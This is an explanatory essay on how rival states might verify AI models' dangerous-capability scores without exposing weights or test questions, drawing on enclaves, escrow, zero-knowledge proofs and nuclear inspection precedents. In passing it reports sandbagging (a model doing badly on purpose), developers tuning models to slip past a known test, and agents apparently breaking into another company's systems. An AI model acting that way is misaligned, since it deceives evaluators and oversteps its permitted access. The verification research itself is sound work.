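# Trusted intermediaries, secure enclaves and escrow for checking AI models between parties who distrust each other

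## What has to be shown, and what has to stay secret

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess whether the others are keeping to it. States have done this for decades with missiles and uranium. With artificial intelligence (AI), the difficulty is that the files needed as evidence are the same files that must stay secret. The simplest way for a state to show a rival what its best model can do is to hand the model over, but then the secret is lost. Researchers have therefore looked for arrangements in which an intermediary, which can be a person, an institution or a machine, examines the secret files and passes on only a conclusion of an agreed kind.

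Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that no AI model goes into wide use until it scores below a set threshold on a test of how much it helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. A has a new model it wants to release, and B has written a test. A will not show B the model, and B will not show A the questions, since A could then train the model to fail only those questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses a very similar rule as an example of what states might want to check.

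A fears that an examiner with enough access to judge the model may also be able to steal it or learn how A built it. B fears that A could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one, or retrain the tested model soon afterward.

A's fear has a long history outside AI. Inspectors who come to a military base to look at warheads may also learn where the base is weak, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about Iraq's security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one main reason is that inspectors would have to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets. In each case the damage comes from what inspectors learn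 that has no bearing on the agreement. A check that revealed only whether a party was complying might face no tradeoff. Arms controllers call a device or procedure built for this purpose an information barrier. An example would be a sealed box that measures a warhead and lights either a green lamp or a red one.

Baker and colleagues give reasons why questioning A's public chatbot would not be enough for B. B would learn nothing from public products about models that A runs in private, for instance for cyber attacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester's account or style of question and give specially prepared answers. B may also care about things it cannot determine from behaviour alone, such as whether someone trained the safeguards out of a model or whether they were weak from the start.

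### Weights, code and training data

An examiner may need to look at a model's weights, code and data. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Baker and colleagues mostly use "code" to mean the recipe for training, which includes the model's architecture, the optimisation method and the settings. The data are the text and other material used in training and, for some rules, also the prompts the model receives and the answers it gives after release.

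No visitor can memorise a model's billions of weights, so stealing them requires a cable, a drive or a network connection. But a visitor can remember a good idea from the training code. Searching bags therefore helps protect the weights but does little to protect such ideas.

Once any of these secrets has been copied, nobody can take the copy back. If A lends B ten kilograms of uranium, A can weigh what B returns. But if A lends B a file, and B returns it or deletes it in front of witnesses, A learns nothing about other copies. Harack and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that data has not been copied. It is often easy to show that something exists, but showing that it exists nowhere means ruling out every place it might be. A treaty can punish a leak of weights but cannot undo it, so the protection has to be in place before the examiner gets access to the file.

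The same asymmetry hurts B. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four claims, which in the running example come out roughly as follows:

- the model that A declares really is the one A trained and runs;
- that model scores below the line;
- A's known data centres are not running anything large that A has left out of its declaration;
- A has no hidden data centres.

A rational cheat will target whichever of these claims is easiest to fake, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. An intermediary who can examine the model can verify its score and help establish that it is the right model, but that examination can't show that no other model is kept elsewhere.

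### The basic concepts

The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover must show that it keeps the rule, and the verifier wants to be convinced. Here A is the prover and B is the verifier, and they swap roles when B has a model to release. A prover can also be a company, and a verifier can be a third party. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a third-party verifier for nuclear material, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Harack and colleagues assume throughout that the prover follows the procedure only where cheating would be detected.

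A commitment is a short string that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 64 characters. Suppose A hashes the model's weights on 1 March and gives B the result. B cannot recover the weights from this string. In June, the testing machine hashes the file A provides. If the two strings match, it is the March file. If A had changed even one weight, the strings would be completely different. B can commit to the test questions in the same way, so A can be sure B has not added harder ones after seeing early results.

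Commitments also allow spot checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on the cables hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random picks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 picks give a 96% chance of catching the prover, however much traffic there was.

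A secure enclave is a part of a computer that hardware isolates so that even the computer's operator should not be able to see or alter what runs there. It is also called a trusted execution environment, and the wider technology is called confidential computing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the general aim as letting one side run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, while assuring the other that the right code ran on the right data. A and B would both read and approve a small testing program. A would encrypt the weights and B would encrypt the questions so that only that program, running on a particular chip, could decrypt them. The program would then run the test, and the chip would sign the result.

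Because A cannot read B's questions, it may worry that they are designed to extract the weights bit by bit. Baker and colleagues answer that the program can release only a pass or a fail, so very little information can leak. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues also see reasons to expect that attackers can break current versions of the hardware.

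An attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software it has loaded. Before B sends any questions, the chip sends a signed hash of the program it is running, and B compares this with the hash of the program B approved. A match shows that the chip is running the approved program, but how far B can trust that program depends on how carefully B read it beforehand.

The signature relies on a secret key that the chip's maker put in the chip, so believing the signature requires trusting the maker. The root of trust is the key or component that all the attestations depend on and that the parties must accept without further proof. If a firm in A's country made the chip, B is trusting that firm and anyone who can pressure it. Cankaya and colleagues try to base the root of trust on physics instead. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of every signal that goes to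 the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only the correct hashes are leaving, and the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

A neutral data centre applies the idea of an enclave to a whole building. Both sides build or inspect the site, guard it together and run sensitive computations there, and neither can read the other's data.

In escrow, one party deposits weights, code or keys with a third party, who releases them only when stated conditions are met. For example, A might leave an encrypted copy of the released model with an institution in a third country, agreeing that examiners may open it if B makes a formal accusation and a panel finds the accusation serious. To avoid relying on one keyholder, A can use a threshold scheme to split the key among five holders, so that any three can rebuild it but any two together learn nothing about it.

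A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to them, and the prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier puts both balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them, brings them out and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red. For an AI model, the statement would be something like "the weights behind the string 9c41… score below the line on these questions". Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already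 prove to an outsider that something happened without giving away weights or data.

### Six arrangements

Two more arrangements need little technology. In a supervised reading room, experts read files on A's machines at A's premises and leave with only the notes A lets them take. With remote access, which researchers call structured access, outsiders send questions or approved analyses to the model through a channel that A controls and never hold a copy of it.

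| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading room | The visiting experts see A's code or other files while they are in the room | The visitors' discretion; that A has put the real files on the screen |
| Remote access | Nobody outside A sees the weights; A can see the questions | That A has connected the testers to the right model and treats them like any other user |
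| Enclave | No person, if the hardware holds; the weights and questions meet only inside the chip | The chip's maker, its keys and its resistance to attack |
| Neutral data centre | No person, if the building holds; the weights and questions meet only on its machines | The joint inspection of the site and its hardware, and the guards |
| Escrow | Nobody until release, if A encrypts the deposit; then the examiners whom the terms name | The depositary, the keyholders and the wording of the release conditions; that A deposited the right file |
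| Proof without an intermediary | Only A sees the weights; in the plain form A also sees the questions | The mathematics and the software that implements it; that A deploys the model it committed to |

The running example has two secrets, A's weights and B's questions, and the second is easy to forget. Remote access and a plain zero-knowledge proof both protect A's weights well, but in both A does the computing and so can read B's questions. B could accept that if it has enough questions to use each one only once. Otherwise the candidates are the enclave and the neutral data centre, which keep each side's secret from the other during the same test but require both sides to trust a piece of hardware or a building. Making either one trustworthy looks difficult, which is why so much of the technical work goes into chips and sites.

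*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and describes the three approaches as complementary. A group of American, Chinese and European authors published the paper in November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, which works on international dialogue about AI safety. Going by the ordinary meaning of those terms, the reading room and remote access are oversight-based, the zero-knowledge proof is proof-based, and the neutral data centre is infrastructure-based. The enclave fits two categories, because it is infrastructure that produces a signed proof. Escrow doesn't fit neatly into any of them, but it is closest to oversight because an institution ultimately decides when to open the deposit.

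The three-way division is useful for asking what a government would have to build or permit. It is less useful for A's question of who gets to see the weights, so the table sorts by that instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, uses another division that includes software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers have no row in the table because they do not examine a model on anyone's behalf. They matter because they might report a model that A never declared, which no examiner of a declared model can find.

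### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. After his visit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the announcement left open what would count as an incident. China's Foreign Ministry also announced the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue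 must not drift toward global governance.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks and lists the presidents' next meeting as the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

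Neither government has publicly agreed to any verification of models. The reported results of the two summits are a dialogue, a channel and a statement of principle, none of which obliges anyone to open a model to an examiner. The principle is also an awkward place to start, because Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, which include the running example, their rating goes from "no" today to "yes" after the same five years. The Washington think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for rapid growth in AI capabilities.

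## Agreeing the question and the answer that may be reported

An examiner cannot check a promise that "the model is safe", because A and B could read the same test results and still disagree about whether A had kept it. They need a claim that can be judged true or false by a procedure both accepted beforehand. In the running example, the claim might read: "The file with the hash 9c41…, run by the agreed program with the agreed settings, correctly answers fewer than 20% of the 400 questions that B committed to on 3 March."

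The settings matter because a model that refuses every dangerous question scores close to zero, even though a user who gets round the refusals may still get dangerous help from it. B will probably want the claim to cover a version that A has trained not to refuse, in which case the agreement has to identify both files and say how they are related.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say the main difficulties are testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides and having a test that works. To confirm that the right model is being tested, they suggest showing that its code and weights match those used in training or deployment. They are less hopeful about the test itself, because the science of evaluating models is still young. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of the test as a separate problem, because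 a verifier can establish that a model scores below a threshold without knowing whether that threshold keeps anyone safe. An intermediary's "yes" therefore gives little assurance if the test is poor.

A and B also have to settle how often the check may be wrong. Suppose the 400 questions are a sample from a larger pool, and the model would get exactly 20% of the whole pool right. Chance alone would put its score between about 16% and 24% in 95 tests out of 100. If any score below 20% passed, this model would pass almost half the time. The parties could instead agree that a score below 16% passes, a score above 24% fails and anything between is unclear. The model would then pass only about once in fifty tests.

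An unclear result could trigger a second test with 1,600 fresh questions, which halves the margin of error. The agreement needs a default in case that result is unclear too. Holding the release back would put the burden of proof on A, which seems right for a rule meant to restrain releases, though A will want a deadline so that B cannot stall. The agreement also needs to limit the number of attempts, because with a 2% chance of a lucky pass each time, the borderline model would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

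### Green lamps and red lamps

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this kind of question for three decades. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to study how the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries had taken out of their weapons programmes. Some of the plutonium was still in classified forms. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, recounts that the experts quickly saw that ordinary instruments would reveal secrets if inspectors could read the raw data. They settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass.

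In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (2001), Langner, Hsue and colleagues describe the machine they designed to answer these questions. One detector measures the energies of gamma rays from the container, which identify plutonium and show the proportions of its isotopes. The plutonium counts as weapons-grade if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Another detector counts neutrons, and the two sets of data together give the mass. A computer in a shielded cabinet compares the results with the thresholds and outputs only yes or no.

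The rest of the design keeps any other information from getting out. The computer has no hard drive. It stores its program in read-only memory and the measurements in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The operator has a few switches and no keyboard. If someone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

Such strict secrecy made the machine hard to repair. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and that the team spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested letting only the host read error codes. That would be awkward in the running example, because an error report detailed enough to help A might also show A some of B's questions. The list of permitted answers should probably include "The program crashed",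 with an agreed procedure for what happens next.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, but American and Russian laboratories kept working on the machine, which they called the AVNG. Russian scientists built it at Sarov, a nuclear weapons centre, and demonstrated it there in June 2009. In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe tests on three certified plutonium samples, two of 1 kilogram and one of 3.5, with the mass threshold set at 2 kilograms. They also measured a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lamps showed the correct pattern every time, and the machine shut itself down when the team opened a door or cut the power.

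The American observers sat in a separate conference room with a telephone and watched video of each morning's work in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and once asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave.

### What a lamp leaves out

Norway and the United Kingdom started a similar project in 2007, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help inspect one that has them. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a week-long exercise in which they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state dismantling a bomb and Britain sending the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The jointly designed box showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light otherwise, then deleted its data. The inspectors got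 a green light all four times they used it.

The inspectors ended the exercise confident that the same object had moved through the whole dismantling process, because they had also used seals, cameras and radiation sweeps. They could not confirm that the object had been a bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the initialisation problem, and they concluded that a green light for plutonium would not by itself rule out cheating by the host. Inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared, so if the host declares no mass, the box has no declared mass to check.

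A has the same opportunity, since it could submit a model other than the one it means to release. B would be helped by a commitment made early in training and by evidence from the data centre about which model file is being used to answer users, but the test itself provides neither.

According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team later tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis and tried it on standard samples in 2014, but still called it a research tool. In *Investigating the method of UK* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues re-examined the published algorithm and found discrepancies in how it fitted the gamma-ray peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Reistad's institute had helped build the box, so this was partly the project checking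 its own work. If A and B published their testing program but kept the weights and questions secret, outsiders could look for such mistakes as well.

### Attributes and templates

The Trilateral and UK-Norway machines check attributes, meaning agreed properties such as a minimum mass. An inspector can instead match a template, by accepting one warhead as genuine and then checking that others are the same. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that attribute checks are easier to cheat, because a host who knows the thresholds knows which diversions will go unnoticed. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the host can remove metal from a 3-kilogram object until just over 2 kilograms are left. A template would reveal the missing metal, but it requires a trustworthy reference warhead and a way to compare secret objects.

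For AI models, these difficulties are reversed. Template matching is easy because it takes only a comparison of file hashes. It is stricter than any test a physicist could run on a warhead, and perhaps too strict, because even a harmless fix to the weights breaks the match. A and B would need a rule for small updates, or A would have to repeat the test after every one. The attribute is harder to test, because no detector measures dangerousness the way a neutron counter helps to measure mass.

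*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to check that warheads match without recording the secret. Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals are equal, he is convinced that the bags matched, but he can't work out how many marbles they held because he never learned the starting number. If Alice rigs one pair, there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves it uninspected.

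To check a warhead, the host shines neutrons through the object onto a bank of detectors. The resulting pattern would reveal the design, much like an X-ray, so before the inspection the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, preload and measurement add up to the same total at every detector, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake makes the totals uneven.

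A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The inspector therefore waits until the detectors are preloaded before choosing which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object under inspection. A host with one fake and one set preloaded to match it has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and according to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence reaches 95% after five rounds.

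In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with blocks of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead. They used seven detectors filled with a liquid in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. An identical arrangement of blocks gave about 1,200 bubbles in each detector. Swapping the arrangement left to right, adding a steel block or removing one clearly changed the result. Replacing one steel block with aluminium gave a result that chance would produce about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues say that whether this counts as catching a fake depends on what the host and inspector have agreed. A and B must likewise agree on error rates.

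Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, were less convinced. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they note that the method shows only that objects are alike, so without a trusted reference, all of them could be empty containers. They also found that any result that is not flat exposes part of the preload, and that the inspector would see all of it if the neutron source never came on. A misalignment too small to notice in one test could add up to a readable picture over many.

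### Why none of them became routine

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons before its engineering was finished. Mayhew argues that, with more time, the parties could probably have resolved their remaining disputes over who would authenticate the equipment, who would pay and when monitoring could end. One unofficial estimate put the cost at only $10 million a year. But the United States and Russia declared the study complete in 2002, and no body had a mandate to put the results into practice.

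The technical objections are real too. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says an optimal protocol for verifying warheads is still not fully worked out after decades of research. There was also less demand for one than it might seem, because the big arms treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without looking inside a warhead. A and B could likewise agree on a limit that doesn't require inspecting the weights, such as a number of chips. That would be easier to check, but it wouldn't show whether a particular model helps someone build a weapon.

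### How much an answer can give away

A report with *m* possible versions can reveal at most log₂(*m*) bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

| What B receives | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail or unclear | 1.6 bits |
| Three lamps, as on the AVNG | 3 bits |
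| A score to the nearest tenth of a percentage point | 10 bits |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 1,000 bits |
| A ten-page report, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character | 240,000 bits |
| The weights | 16,000,000,000,000 bits |

At one yes-or-no answer per second, it would take about 500,000 years to get the weights out. A thousand answers are too few to leak the weights, but they could reveal a few training settings. If B knows that A's learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) is one of 1,000 plausible values, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. A ten-page report could contain much of a training recipe, and nobody could tell from its length whether the writer had hidden one in it.

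B can find those settings much faster if it can choose each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose B may only ask whether the learning rate is above some value. It needs 999 questions to be sure of finding the exact value if it has to submit them all at the start, but only ten if it can use each answer to halve the remaining range. B can use the same method on the test score, asking "Is it below 20%?", then "Is it below 10%?" and so on, and soon learn a number that A agreed to keep private.

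A would therefore want the program and thresholds fixed before the first test. Limiting the output also helps, even if B includes some hidden questions to probe the model. If A releases four models a year and allows three tests of each, B gets at most twelve bits a year from pass-or-fail answers. Reporting scores in broad bands instead of exact numbers reveals less per test. Holding back all the answers until the end of the quarter stops B from using one answer to plan the next test, and gives secrets time to become outdated.

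These limits also protect B. Each time A submits a slightly different model and sees whether it passes, A learns something about the questions. With enough attempts, A could train a model to get past that particular test.

The arithmetic is correct only if it includes everything B can observe. If a result may arrive at any second within an hour, its timing could carry almost 12 more bits, so the answer should come out at a fixed time. Bits also don't measure importance, and a single yes to "did A train this model on intercepted messages?" could do more harm than a thousand test results. The hosts in the UK-Norway exercise noticed that individually harmless answers can become sensitive in combination. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

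### How far a bare yes can convince

B may reasonably object that a green lamp is easy to fake, since B sees no transcript, no list of wrong answers and no sign of whether the program ran properly. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* calls the search for absolute confirmation in warhead inspections "a fool's errand", because proof might require opening the weapon, which no owner will allow. On that view, inspectors have to accept some doubt.

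The usual reply is that B can test the machine on objects B already understands. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how this worked at Sarov. In open mode, with plutonium that was not secret, a screen displayed all the measurements next to the lamps, while in secure mode there were only the lamps. The computer that did the measuring received no signal showing which mode was on, so it could not give true results in one mode and false results in the other. On the last day the operators measured a sample in open mode, filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified, and measured the sample again as if it were secret.

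A and B could do the same with public models. They would first run the testing program on some models known to be harmless and some that B has trained to give dangerous help, with the full results visible to both. Then they would run it on A's model with everything hidden except the verdict. If 60 independently made dangerous models all failed the test, B could be about 95% confident that the program passes fewer than one in twenty models of that kind, but 60 variants of one model would be much weaker evidence.

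This reply answers most of the worry about a broken or crudely rigged machine, but it works less well for AI than for plutonium. A neutron counter can be built without any means of identifying whose metal it is measuring, but a testing program has to read the weights, so B still has to inspect the program for hidden code that could recognise A's file and pass it. Langner and colleagues also warned that the unclassified samples used for calibration may be quite unlike the secret objects, and A's newest model may likewise differ from every public one.

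Calibration also can't rule out sandbagging, where A's model does badly on purpose. Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. The program could work perfectly and still report a low score that is poor evidence of what the model can do. A human assessor who read the model's answers might notice that it fails easy questions while solving harder ones, which is a reason to let the assessor see them even if they are allowed to report only one bit.

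## Choosing who examines the model

Anyone who reads a model's answers learns more than the verdict, so A and B will both care who the examiner is. The examiner needs enough technical skill to draw out abilities that don't show in the model's ordinary behaviour. If the test is about weapons of mass destruction, some of the examining team must also understand the weapons. Few people know both subjects, and most of those who do already work for a government or an AI company.

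The examiner should also be independent of both states, which is harder than being independent of the company. An auditor with no ties to the developer may still be loyal to the developer's country. A will want to vet anyone who could see its weights, and B will want to vet anyone who could see its questions, but a person with a high security clearance from one government tends to look like its agent to the other. The parties could split the work so that A's people handle only the weights and B's people handle only the questions.

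Neither side should be able to stop an examination by withholding money, so A and B could each pay several years' costs into a fund in advance. The examiner also needs protection from orders to disclose what it knows. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to help the state's intelligence work, and American courts can order a company or a charity to hand over documents. A confidentiality contract does not override either of these powers. International organisations are better protected, because their host states agree by treaty not to search their premises or seize their files.

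The parties also need a way to remove a bad examiner. If either side can dismiss the examiner at will, the examiner will be careful not to annoy that side, but if neither can, an incompetent or corrupt examiner stays. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, faced this problem in 2002. The United States, its largest contributor, accused the director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and won a vote to remove him. A year later, an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful.

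### Six candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of how each candidate would look in the running example.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence from A and B | Clearance | Money | Protection from disclosure orders | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's national institute | High | None from A | From A only | A pays | None against A | By A alone |
| Non-profit evaluator | High, but few staff | From the company more than from its home state | For a few staff at most | Donors | Weak | Companies can end its access |
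| Commercial auditor | Uneven | Weak if the company pays | For some staff | Client | Weak | By the client, or by a licensing body |
| Neutral state | Limited | Fair, but exposed to pressure | Its own | Its own budget | Good against A and B, none against itself | By agreement of A and B |
| Joint team | High | None, but the loyalties oppose each other | Each side clears its own members | Each side pays its own members | Good if a treaty grants immunity | Each side can reject individuals |
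| International agency | Still to be built | Good on paper | Each state can object to inspectors | Members' dues | Strong | By vote of the members |

National institutes have done the most relevant work. In late 2024, the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models (the most capable ones) than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models.

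The closest match to the running example is in another department, where the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. A private evaluator would struggle to do the same. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things only the federal government can offer.

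CAISI's independence is much weaker than its skill. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticises the administration for lifting export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining its decision or saying what had made the model safe. LawAI describes a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the standards agency it now belongs to. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* asks for special hiring powers and competitive pay. These proposals would make CAISI better at examining models for the US government, but would not make the Chinese government see it as more neutral.

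China has no direct equivalent. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions, several of which test models, but the network itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

METR, a non-profit in California, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for several years. In 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into another company's systems. It does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, but they have given it free access to models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose founder Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, focuses on how outsiders should audit AI companies. It has proposed a scale of assurance levels, the highest of which would be strong enough to support a treaty. Groups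 like these could write the test program or check it for mistakes. It would be harder for them to be the sole examiner, because a developer can refuse them access and a court can demand their files.

Commercial auditors have an older problem, since the firm they examine usually pays them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would rule out a bonus for a pass, but an auditor who reports a fail may still lose next year's contract.

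Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit. A and B could copy all three measures, but random assignment would not prevent bias from national loyalty if every auditor on the list came from A.

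A neutral state such as Switzerland or Singapore could host the examination or supply its chair, but none has yet examined a frontier model on behalf of two rivals. The precedent from Korea is discouraging. The 1953 armistice created a commission of four neutral countries to check that neither side was bringing in new weapons. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the members often divided according to which side had chosen them. The American-led command suspended the inspections in the South in 1956. A neutral state chosen jointly by both rivals would be better, but it would still depend on one or both of them for trade and chips.

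Joint teams do not need to be neutral. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint nuclear inspection agency since the early 1990s, in which Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors examine Brazilian ones. B would trust a report from its own experts far more than one from A's. But those experts could also make the best use of A's secrets, so a joint team suits a test in which its members guard the machine and approve the program but never read the weights. For the running example, this looks like the best of the six options, perhaps with a small secretariat from a third country to hold the money and records. The British and American tests of 2024 show that two governments can run an examination together, but those governments are allies.

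An international agency would have the strongest legal protection, but no body that includes both the United States and China tests frontier models yet. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Either would still have to recruit testers. The United Nations brief gives the difficulty of finding a third party that everyone trusts as a reason to rely on hardware. Still, anyone designing an AI agency could learn from two bodies that have handled other states' secrets for decades.

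### How nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secrets

The IAEA's rules are in its statute, in a standard safeguards agreement from the early 1970s and in an additional protocol from 1997. The OPCW's rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality, and in a policy that OPCW members adopted later.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The agency may not pass on what it learns, apart from limited reports to its board and summaries that the states concerned agree to publish. Staff see only what their work requires. | Three levels, restricted, protected and highly protected, according to the harm that disclosure would do. Staff see only what their work requires. |
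| Inspectors' duties | Take no instructions from outside the agency and disclose no industrial or other secrets. | Sign a secrecy agreement that lasts for the job and five years afterwards. Report only facts relevant to compliance. |
| The host's right to refuse an inspector | A state may object before or after an inspector's appointment. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the board takes up the matter. | A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and may object later too, but it cannot remove someone from a team once it has notice of that team's inspection. |
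| Penalties | Discipline by the agency, up to dismissal. The director general can waive an official's immunity. | Discipline by the organisation. For serious breaches the director-general can waive immunity, which opens the way to prosecution. The organisation itself is not liable. |

The OPCW's refusal rule would suit A and B well. A could reject an examiner it suspected of spying, but it could not wait until a test was due and then reject the only examiner who understood the model. The agreement would also need a minimum number of accepted examiners, or A could reject everyone on the list.

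No penalty can undo a leak of A's weights, so A should care more about rules that keep secrets out of inspectors' hands than about penalties for leaking them. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state can ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive design documents on its own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. A could likewise insist that inspectors examine its weights only on A's premises.

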